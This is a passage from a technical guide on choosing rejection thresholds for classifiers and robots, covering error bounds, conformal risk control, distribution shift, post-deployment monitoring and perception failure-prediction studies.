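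They proved that the same form of strategy is optimal for all three versions. The system chooses its best answer for each case, then accepts the case if its expected loss is below a cutoff and rejects it if the loss is above. Cases exactly at the cutoff may have to be accepted or rejected at random. When every mistake counts equally, the expected loss is the chance of a mistake. The proof assumes that these chances are known exactly. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, had already proved the result for the first two versions.

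Under any of the three requirements, the best plan rejects the riskiest lifts first, and the requirement only determines where to stop. Suppose the robot instead accepts a lift with a 30% chance of failure and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the rejection rate unchanged and lowers the expected number of failures, which is an improvement under all three requirements.

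Franc and colleagues show that a score only has to put the tasks in the right order, not equal the chance of failure, as long as the engineers adjust the cutoff to the score's scale. The risk-coverage curve, and therefore the accuracy versus rejection curve, then shows every solution to the bounded-rejection problem that the classifier and its score can provide.

The two methods generally give different cutoffs. With stated costs, the cutoff equals the cost of a rejection, whatever other tasks arrive. A minimum accuracy applies to an average, so the cutoff that meets it depends on the whole mix of tasks. Suppose the scores from 0.95 to 0.50 were the exact chances of success. The first five lifts would then have an average chance of 0.85, so the robot could meet an 85% minimum, on average, while accepting a lift with a chance of only 0.75. If the engineers rejected every lift with a chance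 below 0.85, only three would remain. Their average chance would be 0.90, higher than the factory asked for, but the robot would attempt two fewer lifts.

On the ten test lifts, the methods select from the same four rates:

| Rejection rate selected | Minimum accuracy | Most lifts the robot may reject | Cost of a failure, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% or less | 0 | 0 (tied with r = 0.1) |
| 0.1 | above 70%, up to 77.8% | 1 or 2 | between 0 and 1 |
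| 0.3 | above 77.8%, up to 85.7% | 3, 4 or 5 | between 1 and 2 |
| 0.6 | above 85.7% | 6 or more | more than 2 |

Real scores don't order tasks perfectly, so a minimum accuracy can select a threshold that no value of C would. If the seventh and eighth lifts swapped places in the ranking, a minimum accuracy of 80% would select r = 0.4, but the best total would be at r = 0.1 for C below 1.5 and at r = 0.6 for C above 1.5. With exact probabilities and many tasks this can't happen, because each further rejection removes a lift at least as likely to succeed as the one before, so the number of successful lifts given up per failure avoided never falls.

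### Where the requirement comes from

The table can help people who find one requirement easier to state than another. Franc and colleagues note that costs are difficult to set when mistakes and rejections have different physical units, such as damaged parts and minutes of a person's time. A manager who can't compare the two may still know that the person has time for three bins. That limit gives r = 0.3, which is the best rate on these lifts only if C is between 1 and 2. If a dropped bin is much worse than that, the limit is too tight, and the factory should consider finding more help.

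More test data would make the curve more precise, but it wouldn't settle any of these figures. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a language model that invents the meaning of an acronym, which does less harm than one that invents the capacity limit of a passenger lift. The two mistakes could look identical on a curve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says it is impractical for general tests to use a penalty that reflects real harm, since the penalty would depend on the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating a threshold in each question instead, even if the number is arbitrary. An arbitrary number is reasonable for an exam, which aims to grade everyone by the same known rule. In a factory, the number determines how many bins are dropped, so someone has to be able to justify it.

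Scoring a rejection as 0 is also a choice, which treats a rejected lift as neither good nor bad. In practice, the value of a rejection depends on what the person then does with the bin, which a later chapter covers.

### The knee of the curve

One way to choose a threshold without stating a requirement is to use the "knee", where the curve begins to flatten after a steep climb. The position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn, so this choice is less objective than it looks.

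A simple way to find the knee is to take the point closest to the top left corner, where the system would reject nothing and never fail. However, the same lifts and scores can give different closest points depending on how the graph is drawn. If the graph is square and both axes run from 0 to 1, the closest point in the ten-lift example is at r = 0.1. If the engineers start the vertical axis at 0.70 so that the curve fills the graph, the closest point moves to r = 0.3. If they then make the graph a fifth taller than it is wide, it moves to r = 0.6.

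Another method is to draw a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last and take the point furthest above the line. Stretching an axis doesn't affect this choice, but ending the graph early does. In the example, the method selects r = 0.6 over all ten rates, but r = 0.3 if the graph stops at r = 0.5.

A rate of 0.1 suits a factory where a dropped bin matters less than a completed lift, and a rate of 0.6 suits one where a drop matters more than twice as much as a lift. Anyone who picks the knee implicitly assumes how much a drop matters relative to a lift, and a different graph might have led them to the opposite assumption.

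Flat stretches are still useful for ruling out rejection rates, as in the previous chapter's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model gained 3.9 points of accuracy by rejecting a fifth of its answers, and then its curve levelled off. Whether that gain justifies rejecting those answers depends on what the answers are for.

Other shortcuts have the same weakness. The methods that Hendrickx and colleagues list include rejecting a default percentage of cases and setting the threshold high enough to reject every mistake in the training data. For the ten lifts, the second method gives r = 0.6, which implies a C of at least 2 even if nobody has discussed what C should be.

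### From a point on the curve to a working rule

Engineers usually turn the chosen rejection rate into a fixed cutoff on the score. At r = 0.3, the lowest score among the accepted lifts is 0.65 and the highest among the rejected lifts is 0.60. If the robot accepts scores equal to the cutoff, any cutoff above 0.60 and up to 0.65 would have given the same result in the test. The test provides no direct evidence about a new lift that scores 0.62, so the cautious choice is 0.65.

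The alternative is a fixed quota, where the robot collects a batch of tasks, ranks them by score and rejects the lowest 30%. If 50 bins are waiting in the morning, it leaves the 15 with the lowest scores for the person. This works only if the bins can wait to be ranked together.

A quota keeps the person's workload steady, so it suits a factory that must limit rejections. However, the robot will leave 15 bins even on a morning when all 50 are easy, and attempt 35 even when most are risky. A cutoff works better when the factory has stated its costs, because the break-even chance applies to each lift separately, but the number of rejected bins will vary. The next chapter covers how each rule performs when the tasks change.

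When tasks have tied scores, the threshold needs an extra rule for which of them to accept. Suppose again that the robot reports only high, medium or low confidence, so its curve has points only at r = 0, 0.2 and 0.6. If the person can take four bins in ten, an ordinary cutoff must stop at r = 0.2, where accuracy is 0.75. The optimal strategy of Franc and colleagues lets the robot accept tasks at the cutoff with a fixed probability. Here it would reject the two low-confidence lifts and two of the four medium ones at random. Half of the medium lifts succeed, so on average five of the six accepted lifts would succeed, an accuracy of 0.83.

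A straight line between the points at r = 0.2 and r = 0.6 would give 0.875 instead. Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, warns that people commonly draw error-reject curves with such lines, which overestimate performance. Engineers should therefore choose from the measured points or calculate the result of a random choice between them.

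## Will a threshold chosen afterwards hold on new tasks?

A threshold usually does slightly worse on new tasks than in the test used to choose it, because the engineers chose it partly for good results that were due to chance. Separate test data and suitable statistics can keep this drop small. The threshold can do much worse if the tasks themselves change, and no calculation on the old test data can rule that out.

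### Why the chosen point looks too good

Suppose the factory robot's confidence score does not predict success, and every lift has a 70% chance of succeeding. The engineers test ten lifts and look for a rejection rate that gives at least 85% accuracy on at least four accepted lifts. They will find one in 38% of such tests, but the robot will still succeed at only 70% of new lifts. If they had fixed the rejection rate in advance, they would have been misled in at most 33% of tests. Most of the risk comes from the small sample, and searching the curve adds to it.

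Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose the cutoff score for a screening test. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew small samples from one large population and found that the best cutoff varied from sample to sample by chance. With the same cutoff for every sample, the test's accuracy was similar to its accuracy in the full population, so the differences came from choosing the cutoff rather than from the people in the samples.

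The basic remedy is to split the test tasks in two. The engineers draw the curve and choose a threshold on one half, then measure accuracy at that threshold once on the other half, the held-out data. They have to accept the result, because trying another threshold on the same held-out tasks would again favor thresholds that did well by luck.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports results for both halves, using neural networks that sort photographs. Each half had about 5,000 or 25,000 images, depending on the dataset. Of the 38 thresholds, 23 had a higher error rate on the held-out half, and most of the differences were small. The largest increase, from 1.19% to 1.87%, was for a threshold that accepted only a fifth of the images. The number of mistakes rose from about 12 to about 20 in roughly 1,000 accepted images.

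Training data are even less suitable for choosing a threshold, because the system has already adapted to them. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich shows results in which systems set up with training data alone missed their intended coverage on new images. He recommends choosing the threshold on a separate set of tasks.

### How much a test can show

A held-out error rate is still an estimate. Suppose the robot accepts 200 held-out lifts and drops four bins, an error rate of 2%. The true rate could be higher if the robot was lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact upper bound, which is the failure rate b at which so few failures would be just barely plausible. For f failures in k accepted tasks, b solves

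C(k, 0) b⁰(1 − b)ᵏ + … + C(k, f) bᶠ(1 − b)ᵏ⁻ᶠ = δ,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j tasks out of k, and δ is the chance of error that the engineers will tolerate. With f = 4, k = 200 and δ = 0.05, b is about 4.5%. If the true failure rate were 4.5%, the robot would have only about a 5% chance of dropping four bins or fewer. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 4.5%, but not that it is 2%.

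For the ten lifts of the earlier chapters, the same formula gives high upper bounds on the failure rate. At r = 0.3, the robot failed once in seven accepted lifts, and the bound is 52%. At r = 0.6, it succeeded at all four accepted lifts, but the bound is still 53%.

If there are no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ᵏ = δ. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the robot needs 299 accepted lifts without a failure. With one failure it needs 473, and with two it needs 628. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 lifts without a failure. At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free lifts needed is about 3 divided by the limit.

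These figures count only accepted tasks, so stricter thresholds need larger tests. The engineers need about 374 lifts to get 299 accepted ones if the system rejects 20%, and about 748 if it rejects 60%.

### When test tasks resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the robot lifts the same ten bins 30 times each, 300 successes may be little better evidence than ten. In the extreme case, where every attempt to lift the same bin has the same result, the upper bound on the failure rate for new bins is 26% instead of 1%.

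*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much this matters for self-driving cars. Patel and Jung tested software that finds cars in lidar data (three-dimensional measurements made with laser pulses) and rejects uncertain detections. They aimed to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit such as 1%. One of their two data sets, nuScenes, has 6,019 test frames, but these come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position.

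Patel and Jung moved thresholds between conditions, for example from clear weather to rain, and checked whether each still met its limit. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted recordings instead. With 150 recordings, they could not have shown that any threshold met a 1% limit, because that takes at least 299 independent recordings.

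A held-out test is also less reliable when tasks are related. If neighbouring frames fall into different halves, the held-out half nearly repeats the half used to choose the threshold. Engineers should keep each whole recording, or all lifts of the same bin, in one half.

### Why searching many thresholds needs a correction

Splitting the data in half leaves only half the tasks for choosing a threshold and half for calculating its bound. The alternative is to use all the tasks for both steps, but then the bound has to account for the search over thresholds.

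An ordinary 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time. If engineers calculated bounds for 20 thresholds on 20 unrelated sets of tasks, the chance that at least one was wrong could reach 64%. Thresholds on the same curve share most of their tasks, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate after four failures in 200 lifts then rises from 4.5% to 6.6%, and showing a failure rate below 1% requires 597 lifts without a failure instead of 299.

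Testing the thresholds in a fixed order can avoid this problem. The engineers start with the strictest threshold, move towards more lenient ones, and stop at the first that fails to meet the limit. Each test can use the full 5%, because the engineers can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one they test passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The engineers have to fix the order without looking at the outcomes, and choose a sensible place to start. If they start with a very strict threshold, it might accept only ten lifts. Even if all ten succeed, that is too few to show an error rate below 26%, so the search would stop immediately. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that make decisions, uses one half of the data to choose candidate thresholds and the other half to test them, from strict to lenient.

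Without a correction or a held-out test, a threshold has no guaranteed error rate on new cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that people may still mistake the error limit used to choose the threshold for such a guarantee.

### Three methods with a guarantee

Three published methods combine the search and the guarantee. In the table, α is the limit that the engineers set.

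| Method | What it keeps at or below α | How certain the guarantee is | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Error rate on accepted tasks | Holds with probability of at least 1 − δ | Test tasks and new tasks are independent draws from the same source |
| Learn then Test | Error rate on accepted tasks, or many other kinds of average loss | Holds with probability of at least 1 − δ | The same, with candidate thresholds fixed in advance |
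| Conformal risk control | Average of a loss that never rises when the system rejects more | Holds on average over repeated tests | Test tasks and new tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information |

**Selection with guaranteed risk**, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, sorts the test tasks by confidence and uses binary search to look for the most lenient threshold whose exact upper bound on risk is below the limit. With 5,000 tasks the search takes 13 steps, so the method divides δ by 13. A dip in the curve can make the search reject more tasks than necessary, but the guarantee holds because this correction covers every threshold the search tries.

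Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they guaranteed an error rate below 1% while accepting about 78% of images. The held-out error rate stayed below the calculated bound for all 38 thresholds. But if the confidence score is poor, the search can return a bound far from the requested limit, so users need to check the bound.

In **Learn then Test** (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the engineers first assume that each candidate threshold has an error rate above α. They then calculate a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one if that assumption were true. With four failures in 200 accepted lifts and α = 5%, the p-value is 2.6%. The threshold would pass a fixed-order test at δ = 5% if the search reached it, but would fail a Bonferroni test over 20 thresholds,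 which requires a p-value of at most 0.25%. The engineers can use any threshold that passes, and would normally pick the one that rejects the fewest tasks.

The method works even when the curve dips. It can also control several quantities at once, such as the error rate and help rate of a robot that asks people for assistance (covered in a later chapter). In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 1,001 thresholds and left out any that accepted fewer than 25 images.

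**Conformal risk control**, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), adds one imaginary task with the worst possible outcome to the test results, then picks the least cautious setting that still meets the limit. The method requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Failures as a share of all tasks meet this condition because rejecting another task can't add a failure, but the error rate on accepted tasks can rise when a success is rejected.

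Suppose the factory allows at most 20 dropped bins per 100 that arrive. In the ten-lift example, the robot drops two bins at r = 0.1, which is exactly 20%. Adding the imaginary failure raises this to 3/11, or 27%, which is over the limit. At r = 0.3 the same calculation gives 2/11, or 18%, so the method chooses r = 0.3. Because the limit counts all arriving bins, the error rate on accepted lifts can be higher than 20%. If the robot accepts 70% of bins, 20 drops per 100 arrivals is an error rate of 29% on accepted lifts.

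The guarantee is also weaker because it covers only the average over many repetitions of the test. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a system missed. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many repetitions must have exceeded 10%. A company that sets up thousands of robots separately may care mostly about the average, but a factory that sets up one robot has more reason to prefer a guarantee that probably holds for its own threshold.

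*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to the error rate on accepted tasks. It tightens the error limit according to how much the result would change if one task were added to or removed from the data. With 1,000 photographs and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test rejected more photographs than the method did with or without the correction, as expected given its stronger guarantee. *LEC* (2025) also controls the expected error among accepted cases, including in systems that pass cases between two models. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) limits the average of the worst losses instead of the overall average, but it still needs a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

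### When the mix of tasks changes

All three guarantees apply only if new tasks come from the same source as the test tasks. Suppose the robot succeeds at 95% of easy lifts and 50% of hard ones, and that its score separates the two perfectly. During the test, 80% of lifts are easy and 20% are hard. Later, the factory takes on a new product and the mix becomes 50/50.

| Rule | Rejected, old mix | Accuracy, old mix | Rejected, new mix | Accuracy, new mix |
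|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt every lift | 0% | 86% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cutoff that rejects all hard lifts | 20% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Fixed quota that rejects the lowest 20% | 20% | 95% | 20% | 78% |

The cutoff keeps the accuracy steady, but the person who handles rejected bins now gets 50 in every 100 instead of 20. Under the quota, the robot attempts 80 of every 100 bins, 50 easy and 30 hard, and succeeds at 62.5 of them on average, or 78%.

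A cutoff isn't always safe, though. If the factory had asked for a minimum accuracy of 85%, the engineers could have let the robot accept every task, since it reached 86% without rejecting any. After the change, accepting every task gives 72.5%, even though the scores are as good as before. None of the three methods' guarantees would have prevented this.

Testing each kind of task separately gives more protection. Patel and Jung point out that a threshold meeting the limit within every condition also meets it for any mix of conditions, as long as the conditions themselves stay the same. This requires a larger test, with at least 299 independent accepted tasks per condition for a 1% limit. If the robot can tell hard lifts from easy ones, each kind could also have its own threshold.

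When engineers know the new mix, they can reweight the old test instead of repeating it. Each easy lift in the example counts 50/80, or 0.625 times, and each hard lift counts 50/20, or 2.5 times. If the test had 76 successes in 80 easy lifts and 10 successes in 20 hard lifts, the weighted successes total 76 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5 = 72.5 out of 100. This matches the accuracy in the table, and the engineers can redraw the rest of the curve the same way.

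Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee with such weights if the weights are correct and the chance of success for a given kind of task hasn't changed. But the results now depend heavily on the 20 hard lifts. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more test data, and that capping them makes the estimate steadier but usually biased. Reweighting doesn't help with a kind of bin that never appeared in the test, because there are no results for it to give more weight to.

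### When the scores stop tracking failure

The problem is more serious when the robot fails at tasks that score well. Suppose that, of every 100 bins, 50 are easy, 20 are hard in the familiar way and 30 come from a new supplier. The new bins have oily handles and slip half the time, but look like easy bins on camera. The cutoff rejects the 20 familiar hard bins and accepts the other 80, and the robot succeeds on an average of 62.5 of those. Accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, while the rejection rate stays at 20%.

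Patel and Jung found several versions of this problem in their lidar study. They measured how well the uncertainty score separated correct from wrong detections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the KITTI data set, this figure fell from 0.915 for near objects to 0.845 for far ones, and the share of detections that were wrong, before any were rejected, rose from 34% to 76%. A threshold chosen for near objects therefore accepted too many wrong detections of far ones.

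In other cases the threshold failed even though the score separated right from wrong detections as well as before, or better. A threshold chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit gave an average share of wrong detections of 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, although separation rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. There were more wrong detections in rain, and they were spread differently over the frames. The scale of the score also shifted between the two data sets, which had separately trained detectors. The same threshold accepted 8% of wrong detections on nuScenes and about 25% on KITTI, even though the score separated right from wrong better on KITTI.

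These results treat frames as independent, so they are evidence of what can go wrong but not firm estimates of how often it does. Some thresholds held at the 1% limit, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold that stays accurate in new conditions may reject so many correct detections that the system is nearly useless, so engineers should check both accuracy and the share of correct detections accepted.

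*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies systems that learn to imitate an expert's actions, explains that a guarantee that holds when tasks change must either assume something about the change or let the system decline to act in some situations. Its proposed system can stop partway through a task and hand over to an expert.

In tasks with many steps, the robot's actions affect which situations it meets next. If a new threshold makes it attempt more lifts, the resulting situations may differ from those in the test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses part of this problem by limiting the risk of a new policy (a way of choosing actions) using data from one known to be safe.

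### Monitoring after deployment

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to monitor, because engineers can calculate it without knowing how any task turned out. If it rises from 20% to 50%, the mix of tasks has probably changed, and engineers can compare the full range of scores with those in the test for more detail. But the oily bins would not show up in the rejection rate, so someone also has to check how accepted tasks turn out.

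In the factory this is simple because people notice dropped bins. If the robot accepts 80 lifts a day, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 78% means about 17 or 18 drops a day instead of 4, which people would notice almost immediately. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the robot drops about 16 bins in ten days instead of 8. Even with no drops, it would take four days of lifts to show again that the failure rate is below 1%.

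Where failures are hard to see, as with a classifier's wrong answers, people can check a random sample of accepted cases. Checking only cases that look suspicious would miss mistakes made with high confidence. It also helps to find out how some rejected tasks would have gone, where that is safe, because engineers need those outcomes to redraw the whole curve.

Checking every day creates the same problem as searching many thresholds. If the engineers calculate an ordinary 95% bound each morning, eventually one will be too low by chance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a bound that remains valid however often they check it. The bound covers the error rate on accepted cases within a moving window of recent data, and the engineers need correct answers for only a random sample of those cases.

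The engineers should also decide in advance what the robot will do after an alarm. *SHIFT-JEV* prepares two thresholds, one tested on normal data and one on examples of changed data, and switches to the stricter one when it detects a change. It gives no guarantee for kinds of change not covered by its examples, and reports only how often the error limit was exceeded in tests. A cautious response for the factory robot would be to reject all bins from the new supplier until it has attempted enough of them under supervision for the engineers to draw a new curve.

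## What have the curves shown about robot perception?

Software can often predict which images a robot's vision system will misread, and rejecting those images lowers the error rate on the rest. Researchers have found this for tasks as different as labelling the ground in front of a robot and measuring distances in a forest. The curves are weaker evidence that a robot will crash less or finish more of its tasks, because researchers usually draw them from recorded images and test the moving robot separately, if at all.

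*Going Places* (2025), a review of how animals and machines recognise places, explains the appeal of predicting failures by comparing two systems. One is right 99.9% of the time but never detects its own failures. The other is right 99% of the time and detects 99% of its failures. In 10,000 images, the first makes ten undetected mistakes and the second makes one. The comparison doesn't count the correct answers that the second system rejects, but an accuracy versus rejection curve would.

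### Predicting failure from the image alone

Norton and colleagues cite two perception studies for the curve. In the earlier one, published in 2014, Zhang and colleagues built a program called ALERT, which predicts from an image how well another vision system will do on it. ALERT doesn't use the other system's output, so a robot can reject a bad image before the other system processes it.

To train ALERT, the researchers ran each vision system on images with known answers and recorded how well it did. ALERT then learned to predict those results from 14 general descriptions of an image, covering features such as colour, texture and the direction of lines. The researchers trained on half the images, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

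| Task of the vision system | Images | The system's own confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Label each pixel as grass, asphalt, building and so on (eight labels) | Taken by a ground robot | How undecided the system was between labels, averaged over pixels |
| Label each pixel as one of 20 kinds of object or as background | PASCAL, a varied set of photographs | Average score of the segments it chose |
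| Find a room's vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet | 301 indoor photographs | Share of detected lines that fitted no vanishing point |
| Estimate the camera's focal length and rotation | 519 photographs of bedrooms and living rooms | None |
| Predict how memorable a photograph is | 2,222 photographs | None |

ALERT did significantly better than a chance ordering but worse than a perfect one. When a system had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT, and the sum of the two did better than either. The image therefore contained signs of trouble that the system's own score did not reflect.

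Zhang and colleagues argue that designers can't always use the information that predicts a vision system's mistakes to prevent them, because knowing an answer is wrong often reveals little about the right one, especially when the answer consists of a label for every pixel. Some vision systems also don't learn from data, so they have no training to improve. The memorability results fit this argument, since the memorability system already used many of the features that ALERT relied on, and ALERT added less there than elsewhere.

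The random split may have made the ground robot's result look better than it should. If its images came from continuous video, nearly identical frames could have ended up in both halves, which is the problem of related test tasks from the previous chapter.

The horizontal axis of these curves shows the share of images kept, although the paper defines it as the share left undecided. The paper's other results confirm that it is the share kept, because in them a rate of 1 means always deciding and a rate of 0 means never deciding. A system at 0.2 therefore rejects 80% of its images.

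### Checking the sevenfold gain

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the warnings improved a system's score. Under their "risk-averse metric", a system gets 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for an incorrect one and gets 0 for no answer. Most of the tasks have no natural line between right and wrong, so the researchers set a pass mark for each task that 65% of the images would meet. They then chose the best share of images to keep by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held back from training. They report that a system scored up to seven times as many points with ALERT as without it.

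The stated settings don't allow such a large gain. A system that answers every time earns 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image. With perfect rejection, it would give only the correct answers and earn 0.65, so the largest possible gain is a factor of about 1.4.

A second set of results is hard to reconcile with the 65% figure. The researchers varied the penalty C for a wrong answer and looked for the range in which ALERT helped. For the six applications, the ranges were 0.14 to 9, 0.14 to 2.34, 0.41 to 0.67, 0.12 to 0.82, 0.16 to 1.86 and 0.16 to 1.5. They explain that above each range, a system does best by never answering. But if 65% of answers are right, a system that always answers scores 0.65 − 0.35C, which stays positive until C reaches 1.86. No range should therefore end below 1.86, but three do, at 0.67, 0.82 and 1.5.

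Both discrepancies would disappear if 35% of the images had met the pass mark and 65% had failed. Always answering would then score 0.025 points per image and perfect rejection 0.35, which is 14 times as much, so a sevenfold gain would be possible. The penalty at which always answering scores zero would be 0.54, which lies inside all six ranges. This is only a guess from the arithmetic. The paper states that 65% of images counted as correct, and its text doesn't explain the difference.

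The sevenfold increase, if correct, is a gain of only 0.15 points per image, from 0.025 to 0.175. The ratio is large mainly because the starting score was close to zero. The ranges are more informative because the break-even formula converts them into chances of success. An upper limit of 9 means that ALERT could pick out some images on which the system was right about 90% of the time, while an upper limit of 0.67 corresponds to only 40%.

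In a last experiment, ALERT was used to reject individual attributes, such as "striped" or "has four legs", instead of whole images. The program used the remaining attributes to identify categories absent from the training data. For each image, it ignored the attributes that ALERT predicted it would misjudge, on average 12 of 85 for animals and 32 of 102 for scenes. This was more accurate on all four data sets than using every attribute. It was also more accurate than ignoring the same average number of attributes based on the classifiers' own confidence.

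### A drone in a forest

Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a moving robot in 2016. Their drone flew through forest with a single forward-facing camera. Its software estimated the distance to nearby objects, compared 78 possible five-metre paths, and followed the best one. A separate predictor gave each image a failure score.

To train the predictor, the researchers had to know when the drone's software was wrong. During data collection, they mounted a stereo camera beside the drone's single camera and treated the stereo measurements as correct. The predictor learned to estimate how many of the candidate paths in each image the software would mislabel as clear or blocked. It used still images and the apparent motion between frames, so it could respond to a sudden turn as well as to glare.

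The dataset had 60,000 images from summer and winter, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for evaluation. The researchers kept continuous sequences together when they split the images. They acknowledged that a random split would have made the test images more like the training images, but considered their split more realistic for a robot.

Their curves plot the average error of the reconstructed scene against the share of images kept, although their text also defines the rate as the share left undecided. A good curve is low on the left, where the system keeps only its most reliable images, and rises to the right. They call this graph a "risk-averse metric", the name Zhang and colleagues gave to a different measure that awards points.

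The curves covered three ways of estimating distance, which were a neural network, a regression model and the drone's own method, which tracks the camera's movement. For the drone's method, the predictor ranked images better than the built-in uncertainty did. The regression model was less accurate, and its built-in uncertainty was close to useless, but the predictor still worked well.

In the 2014 study, a system's own confidence had often predicted failures better than ALERT did. Daftry and colleagues suggest that a confidence measure based on particular kinds of error misses other kinds. Their predictor also had 50,000 training images, while some of ALERT's tasks had a few hundred images in total, and this difference in data may have mattered just as much.

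In the flight tests, the drone began an emergency manoeuvre whenever the failure score exceeded 0.5. It moved for three seconds without turning, to give the camera a different and steadier view. At 1.5 metres per second, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes, before the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. It flew further with the predictor than without it, and the difference was greater where the trees were denser. A light tether held the drone to comply with regulations.

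The flights are better evidence of practical value than the curves, but they don't show that anyone can choose a good threshold from a curve. The researchers used the curve to evaluate the predictor. They set the threshold to 0.5 in every experiment and don't report deriving that value from their graphs.

The paper also gives no rejection rate for the flights, so a reader can't find the matching point on the curve. The curve doesn't show what happens after a rejection either, because rejected images are left out of the average. In flight, the drone had to do something else after a rejection, and some of the improvement may have come from how well those manoeuvres worked.

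### From whole images to parts of them

The two studies tested vision systems that are long out of date, so their performance results are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers kept the idea of a separate failure predictor and made its predictions more specific.

Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, predicted where in an image a ground robot's obstacle detector would fail, and whether it would miss a real obstacle or report one that wasn't there. Predicting failures by location means that glare in one corner needn't make the whole image useless. A depth sensor provided the correct answers. The robot drove more than 1.4 kilometres indoors and outdoors, which produced about 6 million image patches, and the researchers assigned each whole drive to either training or testing.

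Rabiee and Biswas drew a curve for the failure predictor itself. They ran it 20 times on each patch with parts of the network randomly switched off, and treated disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. After they removed the most uncertain 30% of patches, the predictor was right more than 96% of the time, 6% better than when it used every patch. The removed patches were spread about equally across correct detections, false alarms and the other outcomes, so the gain didn't come from dropping one difficult kind of case.

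The 96% is the accuracy of the forecasts, not the robot's accuracy at detecting obstacles. A forecast that the detector will fail counts as correct if the detector does fail. For the other 30% of patches, the robot has no reliable forecast and must still decide whether to trust the detector.

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) used such forecasts to choose routes. When the robot saw a surface whose depth it would probably misjudge, it raised its estimate of the chance of failure on that stretch. The researchers compared this planner with one that learned only from places where the robot had already failed.

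| Test | Tasks | Completed with forecasts | Completed with past failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car in a city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The tests with real robots were small. By the formula in the previous chapter, 20 successes in 20 independent tasks are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. These tasks were not independent, because the robot learned about the building as it went. The simulation provides stronger support. In it, the planner with forecasts encountered about 3 failures, and the other planner about 17.

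That study has no accuracy versus rejection curve, and a curve over tasks would have only one point because the robot attempted every task. The robot avoided risky stretches by taking another route, which is better than rejecting the task when another route exists.

The researchers also tested a classifier that predicted navigation failures from camera images without first predicting errors in perception. It did about as well as the method that predicted those errors first in familiar surroundings, but much worse in new ones. A curve based only on tests in familiar surroundings could have made the two methods look equally good.

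*PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) estimates the chance that an image classifier is right, taking into account whether the image is unfamiliar. Its score multiplies the classifier's own probability by an estimate of how likely the image is to resemble the training data. That estimate comes from a second network that tries to reconstruct the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

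They tested the score on three sets of images chosen with outdoor robots in mind, showing a lunar landscape, speed signs and a park. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the lunar images, the score separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the classifier's own confidence. But it was slightly worse at separating correctly classified images from ordinary mistakes (0.87 against 0.91). On the speed signs, the two scores were about equal on both tests.

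Which score gives the better accuracy versus rejection curve depends on how many unfamiliar images the robot encounters. The AUROC doesn't depend on that number, so it isn't enough on its own for choosing a score.

### Curves for pixels

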